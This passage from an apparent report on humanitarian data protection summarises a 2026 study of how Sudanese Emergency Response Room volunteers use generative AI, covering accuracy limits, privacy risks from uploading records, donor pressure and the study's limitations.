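The framework treats a government issuing legal identity as lower risk than a private body doing so. That is sensible for an American driving licence, but the ranking needs to be reversed for people under occupation or refugees from their own state, because the government may be the main danger to them. The framework was also built for companies that can cancel a product, and people may go hungry if an aid agency does the same.

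### Chatbots in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms

Even a carefully designed system loses control of data once a volunteer copies it elsewhere. The best evidence comes from Sudan, where a war that began in April 2023 has displaced more than 13 million people. Volunteers there run kitchens, clinics and other relief through Emergency Response Rooms, named after the WhatsApp groups in which they first organised. The network has more than 700 rooms and over 26,000 responders.

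For *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict*, Ali, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 89 of these responders, then interviewed 15 in August and September 2026. Nine of the 15 used generative AI such as ChatGPT in their relief work. Two of the researchers belong to the network. The team removed identifying details from the interviews, used GPT-6 to help translate and code them, and checked the results by hand.

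In the survey, 55% said they used generative AI for this work, 34% said they did not, and the rest were unsure. About 65% agreed that it could be useful in fast-paced relief work, but only 42% agreed that its information was usually accurate. Half worried about exposing sensitive information, and 45% had a stable enough internet connection.

People turned to AI when they could not reach an expert. One volunteer was inspecting solar panels at a dialysis centre without a tape measure and doubted he could return, so he gave Google's Gemini photographs to estimate how much shade would fall on the panels. He then took the result to the engineer, who had already allowed for the shade. Fighting often makes it impossible to consult an engineer, so people are most tempted to use the tool where nobody can check its answers. Volunteers also said that it lacked current prices and information about what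 a neighbourhood needed.

A medical volunteer who had worked on the front line said that "having a phone was itself a crime", because fighters searched phones for signs of support for the other side. A ration card on a smartphone would have put that volunteer at risk, while a plain plastic card might have gone unnoticed.

Volunteers set their own limits on what to share with AI. One, who works with women using support services, stores lists of the women online but would never ask a chatbot to type up a handwritten list. Another has AI draft project descriptions and adds names and budgets afterwards. But three others who described similar limits also described work that seemed to involve uploading names, numbers or original records. Ali and colleagues could not establish whether these three had removed identifying details first.

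Donors also add pressure. One team wrote a proposal itself and used AI only to organise it and make tables, but the donor asked whether AI had written all of it. If donors punish any sign of AI, volunteers writing in a second language may hide that they use it, which would make it harder to discuss what they upload.

The percentages describe these 89 people, not the whole network. The researchers recruited through personal contacts, and most participants needed a connection and some safety to take part, so the volunteers in the worst places are probably missing. The study also relies on what people said they did, since all but one of the interviewees declined to share their screens.

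Ali and colleagues suggest that AI companies should offer lightweight models that work with poor connections. With a model running entirely on a laptop, a volunteer could type up a ration list without sending it to a company abroad, but would still have to delete the file before the next checkpoint in case the laptop was searched.
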